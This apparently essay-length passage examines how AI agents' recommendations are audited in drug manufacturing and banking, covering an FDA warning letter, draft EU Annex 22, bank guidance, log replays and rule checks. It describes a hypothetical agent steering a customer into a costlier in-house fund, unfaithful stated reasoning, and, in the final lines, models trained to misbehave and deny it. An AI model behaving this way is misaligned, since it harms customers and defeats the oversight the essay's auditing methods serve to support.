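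A bank could measure how well its officers catch wrong recommendations by inserting known errors into their normal work, as long as someone intercepts any that the officers approve before a customer is affected. The officers should see only errors that have passed the same audit as the agent's real recommendations. Otherwise the bank would be measuring how well they catch errors that they would rarely see, because the audit would usually stop them.

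The test also has to be large enough to distinguish the two outcomes. If officers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If they catch 4 of 20, it could be as high as 42%, so the ranges overlap. With 50 planted errors, the same catch rates give ranges of roughly 37% to 63% and 11% to 33%, which do not overlap. The bank would also need to record how many sound recommendations the officers rejected, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

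## Drug manufacturing: a warning letter and a draft European rule

In the physician trials, researchers put errors into the advice, where a careful reader could in principle find them. A 2026 enforcement case in US drug manufacturing was partly about something an AI agent had left out.

US drug makers must follow the FDA's rules on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), which cover testing, records and control of the production process. Every firm needs a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and finished batches. If a firm breaks the rules, its drugs are legally "adulterated", even if nobody finds a defect in them.

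### What Purolea's agents wrote

In October 2025, FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan. The firm told them it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. A specification sets the limits a product must meet, and a master record is the template for making every batch, so a mistake in either can affect everything the firm sells.

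The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, has a separate passage with two findings on the firm's use of AI. The firm had failed to review AI-written documents for accuracy and CGMP compliance, which violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), a rule on the quality unit's duties. It had also relied too heavily on AI and had not carried out process validation, which 21 CFR 211.100 requires before drugs are distributed. Process validation means showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. When the investigators pointed out the violation, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

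Most of the letter describes violations unrelated to AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. The firm released products without testing them for microbes, and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit didn't make sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two products, labelled for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs. An AI-written specification that left out microbial testing could explain why the firm didn't do those tests, but the FDA doesn't draw that connection, and a firm in this condition would have received a warning letter even if it hadn't used AI.

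The case is also weak evidence about the agent. The only account of what it omitted comes from the firm, which gave it to investigators who had just found a violation. The letter doesn't record what the firm had asked the agent to do. The agent had good reason to bring up process validation if it was asked what the firm must do before selling a drug, but no particular reason if it was told to write a specification. The published letter also doesn't identify a false statement in any of the AI-written documents.

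Purolea had already stopped making drugs. The FDA asked it to list the discontinued products, explain how it would verify those still in date and on the market, and notify the agency before resuming production. If it restarts and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised human in the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA bases this condition on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the provision on adulterated drugs. It also recommends that the firm hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

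### Looking for what isn't there

If an agent writes a microbial limit into a specification and cites a standard as its reason, a reviewer can look up the standard, and a counterfactual test can show whether the agent would have set a different limit for a different kind of product. Both checks start from something the agent wrote. Purolea's agent apparently wrote nothing about process validation, so a reviewer who read only its documents and reasons would have found no sentence to object to. The reasons could even have been faithful, like those of the hypothetical loan agent that never consulted the second register.

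To find an omission, the reviewer has to work in the other direction, from the requirements to the documents. The reviewer lists what the rules demand before opening the agent's files, then looks for the document that covers each item and for evidence that the firm did what the document describes. For an invented firm, using rules that the FDA cited against Purolea, the result might be:

| Requirement | Document that covers it | Evidence that the firm did it |
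|---|---|---|
| Test batches for objectionable microorganisms (211.165(b)) | Product specification | Laboratory reports |
| Test the identity of each component (211.84(d)(1)) | Component specification | Supplier's certificate only |
| Review batch records before release (211.22(a)) | Release procedure | Signed records |
| Validate the process before distribution (211.100) | None | None |

The empty row shows the omission. In the second row, the firm has a good document but doesn't follow it. No review of the agent's writing would reveal either problem.

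The list has to come from somewhere other than the agent. Asking the agent whether it had left anything out might well have worked at Purolea, since process validation is a basic requirement that probably appears many times in any capable model's training data. But a firm that doesn't know the requirement can't tell whether the agent's answer, or a list it compiles itself, is complete. Somebody has to know that the FDA reads 211.100 as requiring process validation, and Purolea said that nobody at the firm knew this.

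The consultant's audit is therefore a better remedy for the omission than requiring someone to clear every output, because a reviewer could approve each of the agent's documents without noticing that a required one was missing. The FDA's condition does more if the reviewer also has to establish that the documents are "actually compliant", which requires comparing them with the rules.

The agency's wording has varied on who the reviewer should be. The letter calls for an "authorized" representative of the quality unit. Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later spoke of an "expert" one, in remarks quoted second-hand in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). The difference matters because an authorised person might not have known about process validation, as an expert would.

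The same article discusses how much review is enough. If people could review less as a tool proved more reliable, firms would have a reason to build and test better tools. But the FDA hasn't endorsed adjusting review in this way, and quality staff who may be held responsible for a violation have a strong incentive to check everything. A draft European rule does tie the amount of review to reliability, but only for some types of model.

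### What draft Annex 22 would allow

The EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) have annexes on particular subjects, and Annex 11 covers computerised systems. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency's network drafted a new annex on AI together with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of inspectorates, as the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* explains. The six-page draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers "critical" uses, which it defines as those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It sorts models as follows:

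| Kind of model | Critical uses | Non-critical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Static (doesn't learn during use) and deterministic (same input, same output) | Allowed, subject to the annex | Outside the annex |
| Dynamic (keeps learning during use) | Should not be used | Outside the annex |
| Probabilistic (same input may give different outputs) | Should not be used | Outside the annex |
| Generative AI, including language models | Should not be used | Qualified staff must ensure that the outputs are suitable |

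Purolea's specifications and master records look critical under this definition, because they determine what counts as an acceptable product. A firm might reply that the agent only drafted them and that a person made the decision. The draft rule doesn't settle this point, and Drapeau (2026) notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that it never uses the word "agent". An agent built on a language model would fall under the rule's exclusion of generative AI.

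### A camera that rejects vials

To illustrate the draft's requirements for the kind of model it allows, suppose a factory fills glass vials with an injectable drug, and people inspect the vials for cracks. The factory wants a camera and a trained image model to do the inspections instead.

Before any testing, an expert in the process has to approve a description of what the model is for and what it will see, including rare variations. The expert also sets the acceptance criteria, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. So the factory first has to find out how well its inspectors do. Suppose it puts the same 200 cracked vials in front of both:

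| Type of crack | Vials | Caught by the model | Caught by the inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 150 | 150 (100%) | 138 (92%) |
| Hairline | 50 | 38 (76%) | 42 (84%) |
| All | 200 | 188 (94%) | 180 (90%) |

The model does better than the inspectors overall but seems to do worse on hairline cracks. The draft suggests dividing the inputs into subgroups, such as types of defect, and calls for each to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. Fifty vials with hairline cracks are too few, because the model's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 86%, which includes the inspectors' 84%. If the model caught 76% of 500 such vials, the range would narrow to roughly 72% to 80%.

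The vials also have to be new to the model. Nobody who helped develop it may have had access to the test data, the factory must log every access, and it can't normally reuse physical vials from training in the final test. The answers used to score the model also need checking, for example by several experts working independently.

At this stage, the system must use feature attribution (SHAP, LIME or a heat map, where applicable) to record which features of the test data contributed to each classification, and someone must review those features before the factory approves the test results. For a rejected vial, the heat map should highlight the crack. Suppose it highlights glare on the vial's shoulder instead, because the factory photographed all its cracked vials in one session under a brighter lamp and the model learned to detect the lamp's glare. Its catch rate would look excellent on test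 photographs from that session, but it might pass cracked vials on the production line. GMP Insiders' *Annex 22 Draft* gives a similar example of a model that should judge the surface of tablets but relies on the background lighting.

GMP Insiders also assigns this review to qualified subject matter experts, which is sensible because an inspector knows what a crack looks like and a data scientist may not. The draft itself doesn't specify who should review the features, or require anyone to check that the heat map is faithful. The factory could check this easily with a counterfactual test, photographing the same cracked vials under the ordinary lamp and running the model again. If the model now accepted them, the glare had been causing the rejections.

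Attribution is less help with the 12 hairline cracks that the model missed. The heat map for an accepted vial may show nothing near the crack, and a reviewer will notice this only if they already know the crack is there. Reviewers can learn that from the labels during testing, which is the only stage at which the draft requires attributions, but nobody has this information on the production line.

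Confidence scores are meant to send doubtful cases to a person. The system logs the model's confidence in each test result. The factory sets a threshold and should consider having the model answer "undecided" when its confidence is lower. The factory can use the test log to check how many missed vials a threshold would have caught. If the model accepted 9 of the 12 missed vials with more than 95% confidence, a threshold of 90% would send at most three of them to an inspector.

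Once the camera is running, the factory has to monitor the model's performance and check whether the vials still resemble those in the test. It must also evaluate any change to the model, the system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest.

### Monitoring the person as well

Two clauses of the draft cover models that only advise a human operator. If the manufacturer tests such a model less because it only advises, the manufacturer must describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as in any other manual process. The manufacturer must also keep records, and the operator may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is.

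In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade in which the manufacturer can test the model less if it makes the human reviewer a documented, monitored part of the process. He considers the requirement for the reviewer harder to meet, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

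This is stricter than the EU AI Act's articles on oversight, which don't require anyone to measure how overseers perform. It also addresses the problem seen in the trials where AI-trained physicians accepted wrong advice. The draft doesn't specify how to monitor operators. As with the loan officers, the factory could plant known errors, such as cracked vials that the model has marked acceptable, and count how many the operator catches.

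A case from Bhandari's work shows that reviewing every output can miss a pattern of errors. A client's AI tool read reports of deviations (departures from approved procedures, which a factory must investigate) and proposed a risk class for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results by site, they found that one site's deviations were always rated low or medium. The model had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the model didn't find words such as "sterile" in a report, it rated the deviation low or medium, even though some should have been high-risk.

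Bhandari gives no counts and sells compliance advice, so this is an anecdote, but it is believable and relevant to the trade-off the draft offers. Reading single reports more carefully would have helped only if the reviewers already knew what a high-risk packaging fault looked like, whereas comparing sites did not require that knowledge. The draft's other clauses, on testing subgroups such as sites and on checking that inputs stay within the intended use, would have been a better defence than reviewing every output. A manufacturer that cut back on those tests and checks because a person approves each result would lose the more effective safeguard.

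### The objections to excluding generative models

The consultation on the draft ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) objected that limiting critical uses to static models would restrict innovation. It wants regulators to allow dynamic, probabilistic and generative models, including language models, if manufacturers evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. EFPIA, the drug industry's European trade body, had taken a similar position before the draft appeared. Its *Application of AI in a GMP Manufacturing Environment* (2024) argues that the safeguards should depend on the AI's purpose, how much it controls, and how far a person takes part in the decision.

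Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, asks whether regulators are holding AI to the standard they apply to people. Two inspectors can disagree about the same vial, and one inspector can judge it differently at different times. Manufacturers train inspectors and monitor their work rather than ban them for this. Drapeau makes the same comparison and adds that the industry already validates biological tests whose results naturally vary.

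I find this persuasive against the draft's stated ground for the exclusion, since variable output is something that manufacturers know how to measure.

 

It is less persuasive against the draft's other requirements. Drapeau, who expects any route into critical uses to depend on a qualified person, goes through four of them that language models meet badly:

- **Test data.** A manufacturer can't show that its test cases, or near-copies of them, were absent from training data that it has never seen.
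- **Explanations.** A language model's stated reasoning may be unfaithful.
- **Confidence.** The probability that a model assigns to its next word is not an estimate of whether the statement is true.
- **Change control.** The company that hosts the model may alter it without the manufacturer's knowledge.

Two of these problems have partial solutions. The draft allows a manufacturer to collect test data after training has finished, so a factory could test a fixed version of a model on deviations that occurred after the model's release. A factory that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also freeze it and remove most of the randomness from its output. The problems with explanations and confidence would remain, so the factory could still be unable to tell why the model gave an answer or when to doubt it.

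Supporters of admission would use a human reviewer to fill that gap. Drapeau wants manufacturers to qualify each reviewer for a specific task on a specific version of a system, and to repeat the qualification if the person, task or version changes. The reviewer would have to pass tests containing known faults, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. He concedes that this is harder than qualifying someone for ordinary factory work, because the reviewer has to catch failures that may not be visible in the finished text.

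How serious that is depends on the task. Drapeau contrasts a model that finds and summarises earlier deviations with one that determines the probable root cause of a new deviation. In the first task, a reviewer can search the database independently to see whether the model left out a relevant case. In the second, the reviewer has no complete list of possible causes to check the answer against, and investigators may accept a plausible cause before anyone considers the real one. Human review is therefore a reasonable argument for allowing generative models in tasks like the first, but a weak one for tasks like the second.

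### The workshop and the annex's status

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has taken the objections seriously. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' working group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters would decide whether to focus on models' impact on quality and patients, and on how manufacturers can reduce the risks, instead of sorting models by whether they are deterministic.

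The agency held a workshop on the question on June 30 and July 1, 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions. Several concern guardrails, which are controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. The agency asked how reliably guardrails stop fabricated data and wrong recommendations, and how much human oversight a manufacturer would still need with them in place. It also asked whether any critical decisions are beyond what guardrails and oversight could make acceptable in any combination. It expected the workshop to produce a report.

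Annex 22 was still a consultation draft as of November 4, 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of the year for giving the European Commission a final text, and schedules a group meeting for November 25 and 26. The exclusion of generative models is therefore still a proposal, which the final text may narrow or drop.

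## Banks and investment advice: auditing the agent's record and its action

The draft European rule for drug makers would keep generative models out of critical uses. US bank regulators let banks use such models, but their guidance on testing models does not cover them. A bank whose agent recommends loans or investments therefore has to decide largely for itself how to audit the recommendations. It can study the record of what the agent did, or disregard the agent's reasons and test the recommended action against fixed rules.

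### What the April 2026 guidance asks of a bank

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On April 17, 2026, they replaced their guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) supersedes its 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026) also rescinds a handbook booklet and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

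The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

A central idea is "effective challenge", which means that objective experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. They need the expertise to find faults, the independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on what they find. An analyst who finds a flaw in the lending department's model doesn't provide effective challenge if the department can ignore the finding.

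The same concern for independent criticism runs through validation, which a bank normally completes before it first uses a model. It has three components:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers assess the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's outputs with what happened. If a model gave 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default and 90 of them defaulted, it probably needs adjusting.
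- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

A vendor may refuse to share its code or data, but the bank is still supposed to understand the vendor's model and monitor how it performs. Internal auditors evaluate whether the people who validated the model were rigorous, and generally don't repeat the validation themselves.

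Explanations get only a brief mention. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. They don't name a method or ask whether an explanation is faithful, and a bank could apparently choose the comparison and skip the explanations. (The separate duty to give refused applicants accurate reasons still applies.)

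A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should instead use their general risk management to decide what controls these systems need. In the hypothetical loan case, the guidance covers the scoring tool that returned 40%, because it is a statistical model, but not the agent that fetched the credit file, skipped the second register and advised refusal. A bank could therefore validate the tool perfectly without ever examining the agent's failure to check the second register.

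The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI by themselves.

### What governs agents in the meantime

In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still planned on June 12, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies don't appear to have published it by late November. A different request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, mentions agentic AI but is about how the FDIC should examine banks' information technology.

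According to the unnamed sources in the June report, examiners were already asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, and were relying on existing rules about models, outside vendors and consumer protection. By October their questions had become more specific. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, describes regulators asking whether banks can track and audit agents' decisions, what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, and whether people remain involved in key decisions. According to the same report, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks on their plans for recovering from disruption.

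The OCC's November 4 bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), then introduced a framework for examiners that does cover generative and agentic AI. (The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not systems that surpass people.) According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC is the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specific to AI. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it.

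Under the OCC's framework, controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even when the technology is simple. For example, a rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026). According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, examiners may also consider whether an action can be reversed and whether the bank can explain or trace an output. An agent that is hard to explain may therefore need tighter controls.

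Human oversight of high-consequence uses should be meaningful. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says this depends on whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The framework also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary between runs, or if its behaviour changes when a vendor updates it or someone edits its prompt.

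The bank will need evidence of all this. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective. It also says that judging whether the agent stayed within its authority may require a statement of its purpose and a log of its activity.

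The OCC discloses in a footnote that AI helped prepare the framework and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers can't tell from this what the human changed. The audit reports that students submitted unedited had the same problem.

### Rebuilding a recommendation from the log

How much of a recommendation an investigator can reconstruct depends on what the bank chose to keep. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, sets out four levels in FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*:

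| Tier | What the bank records | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security events, and a document justifying why it keeps so little | Low-stakes work with human oversight |
| 1 | Prompts, data sources, tool calls, times and the final decision | Moderate stakes, development and testing |
| 2 | Tier 1, plus reasons the agent writes before each tool call | Regulated activities and decisions that affect customers |
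| 3 | Tier 2, plus full context, protection against tampering, and live monitoring | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems |

Tier 0 exists because a detailed log is itself a store of confidential data that could leak. At that level, human review takes the place of the detailed record. This seems risky for anything important, given how often reviewers in the physician trials accepted bad advice, because a bank that later discovered a mistake would have little to investigate. FINOS also warns that Tiers 0 and 1 fall short of the record-keeping that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk uses, which include credit assessment. (The EU has postponed those duties too.)

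Suppose a customer has $10,000 to invest, and an agent recommends a fund for a human adviser to approve. Two funds on the bank's approved list, A and B, track the same share index. The customer later complains, and the bank pulls this invented Tier 1 log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Read the customer's profile: $10,000, ten years, can accept moderate risk |
| 10:02:15 | Searched the approved list for index funds. Result: B, A |
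| 10:02:19 | Read B's fact sheet: yearly fee 0.60% |
| 10:02:21 | Read A's fact sheet: same index, yearly fee 0.05% |
| 10:02:30 | Recommended $10,000 in B |
| 10:14:02 | Adviser approved |

The log is a complete record of what happened, and it shows that the agent had read both fees before recommending fund B, which costs $55 more in the first year. But it doesn't show why the agent chose B, and every entry is consistent with three possible reasons. The agent may have favoured B because B came first in the search results, because the saved prompt included the bank's preference for its own funds, of which B is one, or because the model had often seen B's name in training.

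At Tier 2, the log might also contain the sentence "B has a longer track record", written just before the recommendation. The timing helps a little, since the agent couldn't have written the sentence in response to a later complaint. But this stated reasoning may not be what drove the choice. Some companies hide part of their models' reasoning from customers. FINOS says that banks using such models can't fully reach Tier 3 and should document the gap.

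FINOS would also like logs to include the tools an agent rejected and why. But if the loan agent never generated the option of consulting the second register, there is no rejection to log.

A better way to find out why the agent chose B is to use the Tier 1 log for a replay. The bank gives the same version of the model the saved prompt and the saved tool results, and runs it 20 times as a baseline. It then changes one thing at a time. The results might be:

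| Change | Runs that recommended B |
|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 |
| A listed before B | 18 of 20 |
| The line about the bank's own funds deleted | 2 of 20 |

The line in the prompt caused the recommendation, regardless of what the agent wrote about track records. If neither change had affected the recommendation, the bank could have swapped the funds' names to test whether the agent favored B because it recognized the name.

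The accuracy of a replay depends on what the bank saved. If the bank recorded that the agent read a fact sheet but not what the sheet contained, the replay would have to use today's version, which may list a different fee. A bank that rents its model from a vendor may also find that the vendor has retired the version the agent used.

The customer has to trust that nobody altered the log after the complaint. A bank can give each entry a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's code, so that altering any entry makes the later codes wrong. A bank that controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so FINOS suggests also posting them to an outside record that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. An auditor could then detect changes without relying on the bank. This would not reveal entries that were missing or false from the start.

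### Testing the trade instead of the explanation

An auditor can learn some things about a recommendation without knowing why the agent made it. If an agent advises a customer with $900 to buy $1,200 of shares, the advice is bad whatever the reason. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, built an audit on this principle. Ordinary software checks each recommendation against eight rules and rejects it if:

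- it names a share outside the permitted list;
- it contains more purchases than the limit allows;
- it buys a share the customer already owns when the task is to add new ones;
- it spends more cash than the customer has;
- it includes an order too small to justify its fee;
- it splits an order in a way that raises the total fee;
- it leaves too much of the portfolio in one share or theme;
- it cites a fact that isn't in the information supplied.

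The two rules on fees need some arithmetic. In the paper's fee schedule, an order costs $2.50 for every $1,000 or part of $1,000, so the fee on an amount a is

2.50 × (a/1,000, rounded up)

One order of $900 costs $2.50 in fees, but two orders of $450 cost $5. Fees are limited to 1% of the order, so the minimum order is 2.50/0.01 = $250. With $400 to invest, two orders of $200 would break both rules.

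Barbieri and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 through this check. On three easy scenarios, both followed all the rules. The researchers then wrote 24 harder ones, with amounts of cash around the points where fees rise, and ran each three times with each of three prompts. That makes 72 runs per prompt for each model. The share that broke no rules was:

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
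| Bare | 60% | 53% |
| With the rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| With the fee arithmetic already done | 100% | 99% |

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models failed at computation, not judgment. The evidence is reasonably good for GPT-5.5. All its failures with the bare prompt concerned fees: 29 splits that raised the total and 18 orders below the minimum. Telling the model the rules didn't help, but giving it the results of the arithmetic removed every failure.

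The conclusion fits Opus less well. Opus gave no amounts in 30 of its 72 bare-prompt runs, which accounts for nearly all of its failures. It may have left them out because it couldn't work out the fees, but omitting an amount is a different error from miscalculating it. Across the two models, the bare-prompt failures were split about evenly between fee errors and missing amounts.

Giving a model the finished calculation also indicates which calculation matters. The cost of two $450 orders is easy to work out, and GPT-5.5 may have split the money because spreading investments is usually sensible, without considering the fee. The experiment can't distinguish this from an inability to do the sum. In either case, the practical advice is to have software calculate the fees before the model answers and check the orders afterwards.

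The failure rates don't measure how often these models give bad advice, because the researchers chose difficult scenarios and gave the models no tools. They also counted any broken rule as a failure, so an unnecessary $2.50 on a $900 order counted as much as spending money the customer didn't have.

The audit software can also make mistakes. The researchers at first limited answers to 500 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word), which cut off one model's answer. The software recorded this as a refusal to recommend anything, and an auditor who hadn't looked at the raw answers would have blamed the model. The researchers then raised the limit to 4,000 tokens and began recording whether each answer was complete.

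### Agreement with a reference portfolio

A bank might instead compare the agent's picks with those of a trusted adviser. Barbieri and colleagues tested five artificial advisers, simple programs with known faults, on 120 scenarios and showed how this comparison can mislead. They measured agreement as the fraction of the reference portfolio's picks that the adviser also made, and stability as the average overlap between the stocks the adviser picked in repeated runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

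| Artificial adviser | Broke no rules | Agreement | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 100% | 92% | 1.00 |
| Matches the reference but splits orders | 58% | 94% | 1.00 |
| Changes its picks between runs | 95% | 32% | 0.13 |
| Cites unsupported facts | 67% | 92% | 1.00 |
| Overspends | 50% | 68% | 1.00 |

The order-splitter agreed with the reference more than any other adviser, including the one that never broke a rule. In 42% of its runs, it made exactly the reference's picks and still broke a rule. The researchers designed it to do this, so the 42% doesn't measure how real models behave. But the result shows that advice can have a high agreement score even when the bank shouldn't carry it out.

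The adviser that kept changing its picks had the opposite problem. It nearly always followed the rules, but it would usually have recommended different shares to two customers in identical positions. A bank that tested only for broken rules would miss this inconsistency.

### A permitted trade that serves the wrong interest

Checking an agent's actions is most useful where its explanations are least reliable, because a persuasive explanation has no effect on software that adds up order sizes. The check takes little enough computation to run on every recommendation before anyone acts on it, and anyone with the same inputs will get the same result. It can also reject a bad trade whose explanation is true. In one of the paper's examples, buying the highest-rated share would have raised a customer's exposure to its theme from 23.0% to 30.7%, against a cap of 20%. The purchase would be wrong for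 that portfolio even if the agent accurately reported that it chose the share for its rating.

The recommendation of fund B passes all eight rules, which test whether the bank may make the purchase but not whose interest it serves. B is on the approved list, the customer can afford it, one order keeps the fee low, and every cited fact is in the record. But the customer pays $55 a year more than necessary, and the money goes to the bank's own fund.

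US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces and which includes not putting the firm's interests ahead of the client's. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires UK firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Both duties still apply when a firm uses an AI agent to give advice, though neither was written with AI agents in mind.

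The bank could add a rule that the agent must recommend the cheaper of two funds that track the same index, since Barbieri and colleagues designed their system to accept new rules easily. That rule would stop this recommendation, but it would not stop the agent from favoring the bank's funds when products differ in several ways and no formula identifies the better one. As with the missing process validation at the drug maker, somebody has to think of the requirement before the software can check it.

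Comparing recommendations across customers can reveal a preference that no rule was written to catch. If the agent recommended the bank's own funds to 170 of 200 customers, and independent experts given the same 200 profiles chose them for 60, the bank would have good reason to run the replay. The bank needs the action check to establish that a trade was allowed, the comparison to detect the preference, and the replay to test whether a line in the prompt caused it.

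Barbieri and colleagues describe the rule on cited facts as a check on the faithfulness of explanations, but like matching quotations to patient records, it tests only whether an explanation is consistent with the record. The whole check also does not verify its inputs. If the customer holds $50,000 of technology shares at another firm and the record omits them, the software will approve a concentrated portfolio as a balanced one.

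### Language models as auditors

Some compliance questions require judgment rather than calculation, such as whether a letter to a customer has a misleading tone. A bank that sends thousands of letters may ask a language model to judge them. The bank would then rely on the model's verdict and, if someone challenged it, on the model's written justification.

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested whether the two stay the same when a model repeats an audit. The study comes from the software company Workday and concerns human resources, not finance. Four models wrote a total of 320 performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. The same models then judged every text against yes-or-no questions, such as whether it stayed within a word limit or had a constructive tone. Each model judged each text 90 times, at its least random setting.

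The verdicts hardly varied. Average agreement between runs was between 99.3% and 99.99%, depending on the type of text and question. The justifications varied much more. Shergadwala grouped those that gave equivalent grounds, and measured the share of runs that fell into the largest group:

| What the judge had to check | Runs with the most common justification |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19% |
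| The career statement is within its word limit | 30% |
| The career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| The review avoids absolute terms such as "always" | 47% |
| The review avoids corporate jargon | 76% |
| The career statement names at least two listed skills | 92% |
| The review includes at least two project examples | 96% |

When checking a 200-word limit, a judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and answer "yes" both times. At least one of the counts must be wrong. The verdict is still right if the text is well within the limit, but if the text has 203 words, the verdict and both counts are wrong, and the matching verdicts hide the error.

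Low figures for style are less worrying, because different justifications may both be accurate. If a judge cites "transform" as an action-oriented word in one run and "lead" in another, both words may be in the text, and two human auditors might well choose different examples. The 35% and the 19% therefore measure different things, though the paper treats both as failures of reasoning. The grouping was also deliberately strict, so the low figures for style may partly reflect justifications that meant the same thing but used different words.

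Shergadwala suspects that judges invent evidence to support a "yes" they would have given anyway. The study didn't test this, and in the format it describes, the justification comes before the answer. Still, the 99% self-agreement is unimpressive, because a judge that always answered "yes" would agree with itself 100% of the time.

One question was whether a headline started with an active verb. The judges agreed with themselves 99.8% of the time, but scored only 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and gives 1 for perfect agreement. This mix of high agreement and low kappa happens when nearly all the answers are the same, because chance alone would then produce almost complete agreement. Shergadwala treats the low score as a statistical artefact and prefers a measure that avoids it, which is fair if the aim is to show that the verdicts were stable.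 For a bank, the low score is also a sign that the judges gave the less common answer too rarely to show much about how they handle it.

The paper acknowledges that it measured stability, not accuracy. To measure accuracy, a bank would have to plant texts that break the rules and count how many the judge catches, much as it would test loan officers. The judges were also older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may count better. Even so, software can count words exactly, so there is little reason to ask a language model to do it. Shergadwala recommends using code to check everything it can verify, and models only for questions such as tone. Barbieri and colleagues reached much the same division of labour with models that gave advice instead of auditing it.

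The study also left out conditional rules, which are common in finance. Suppose a bank requires someone to phone any customer over 75 before a purchase above $5,000. A judge that sees only the recommendation, with no mention of a call, can't tell whether the bank broke the rule or the rule didn't apply. It would need the customer's age, the purchase amount and the call record from the log, and a few lines of ordinary code could then check whether the bank followed the rule.

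## Whether audits find behaviour a model was trained to hide

A bank can test a language model that judges its letters by planting letters that break the rules. Researchers similarly test audits of models by training a model to misbehave and deny it, then seeing whether an auditor can work out what it does. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*, while earlier work had produced only a handful.

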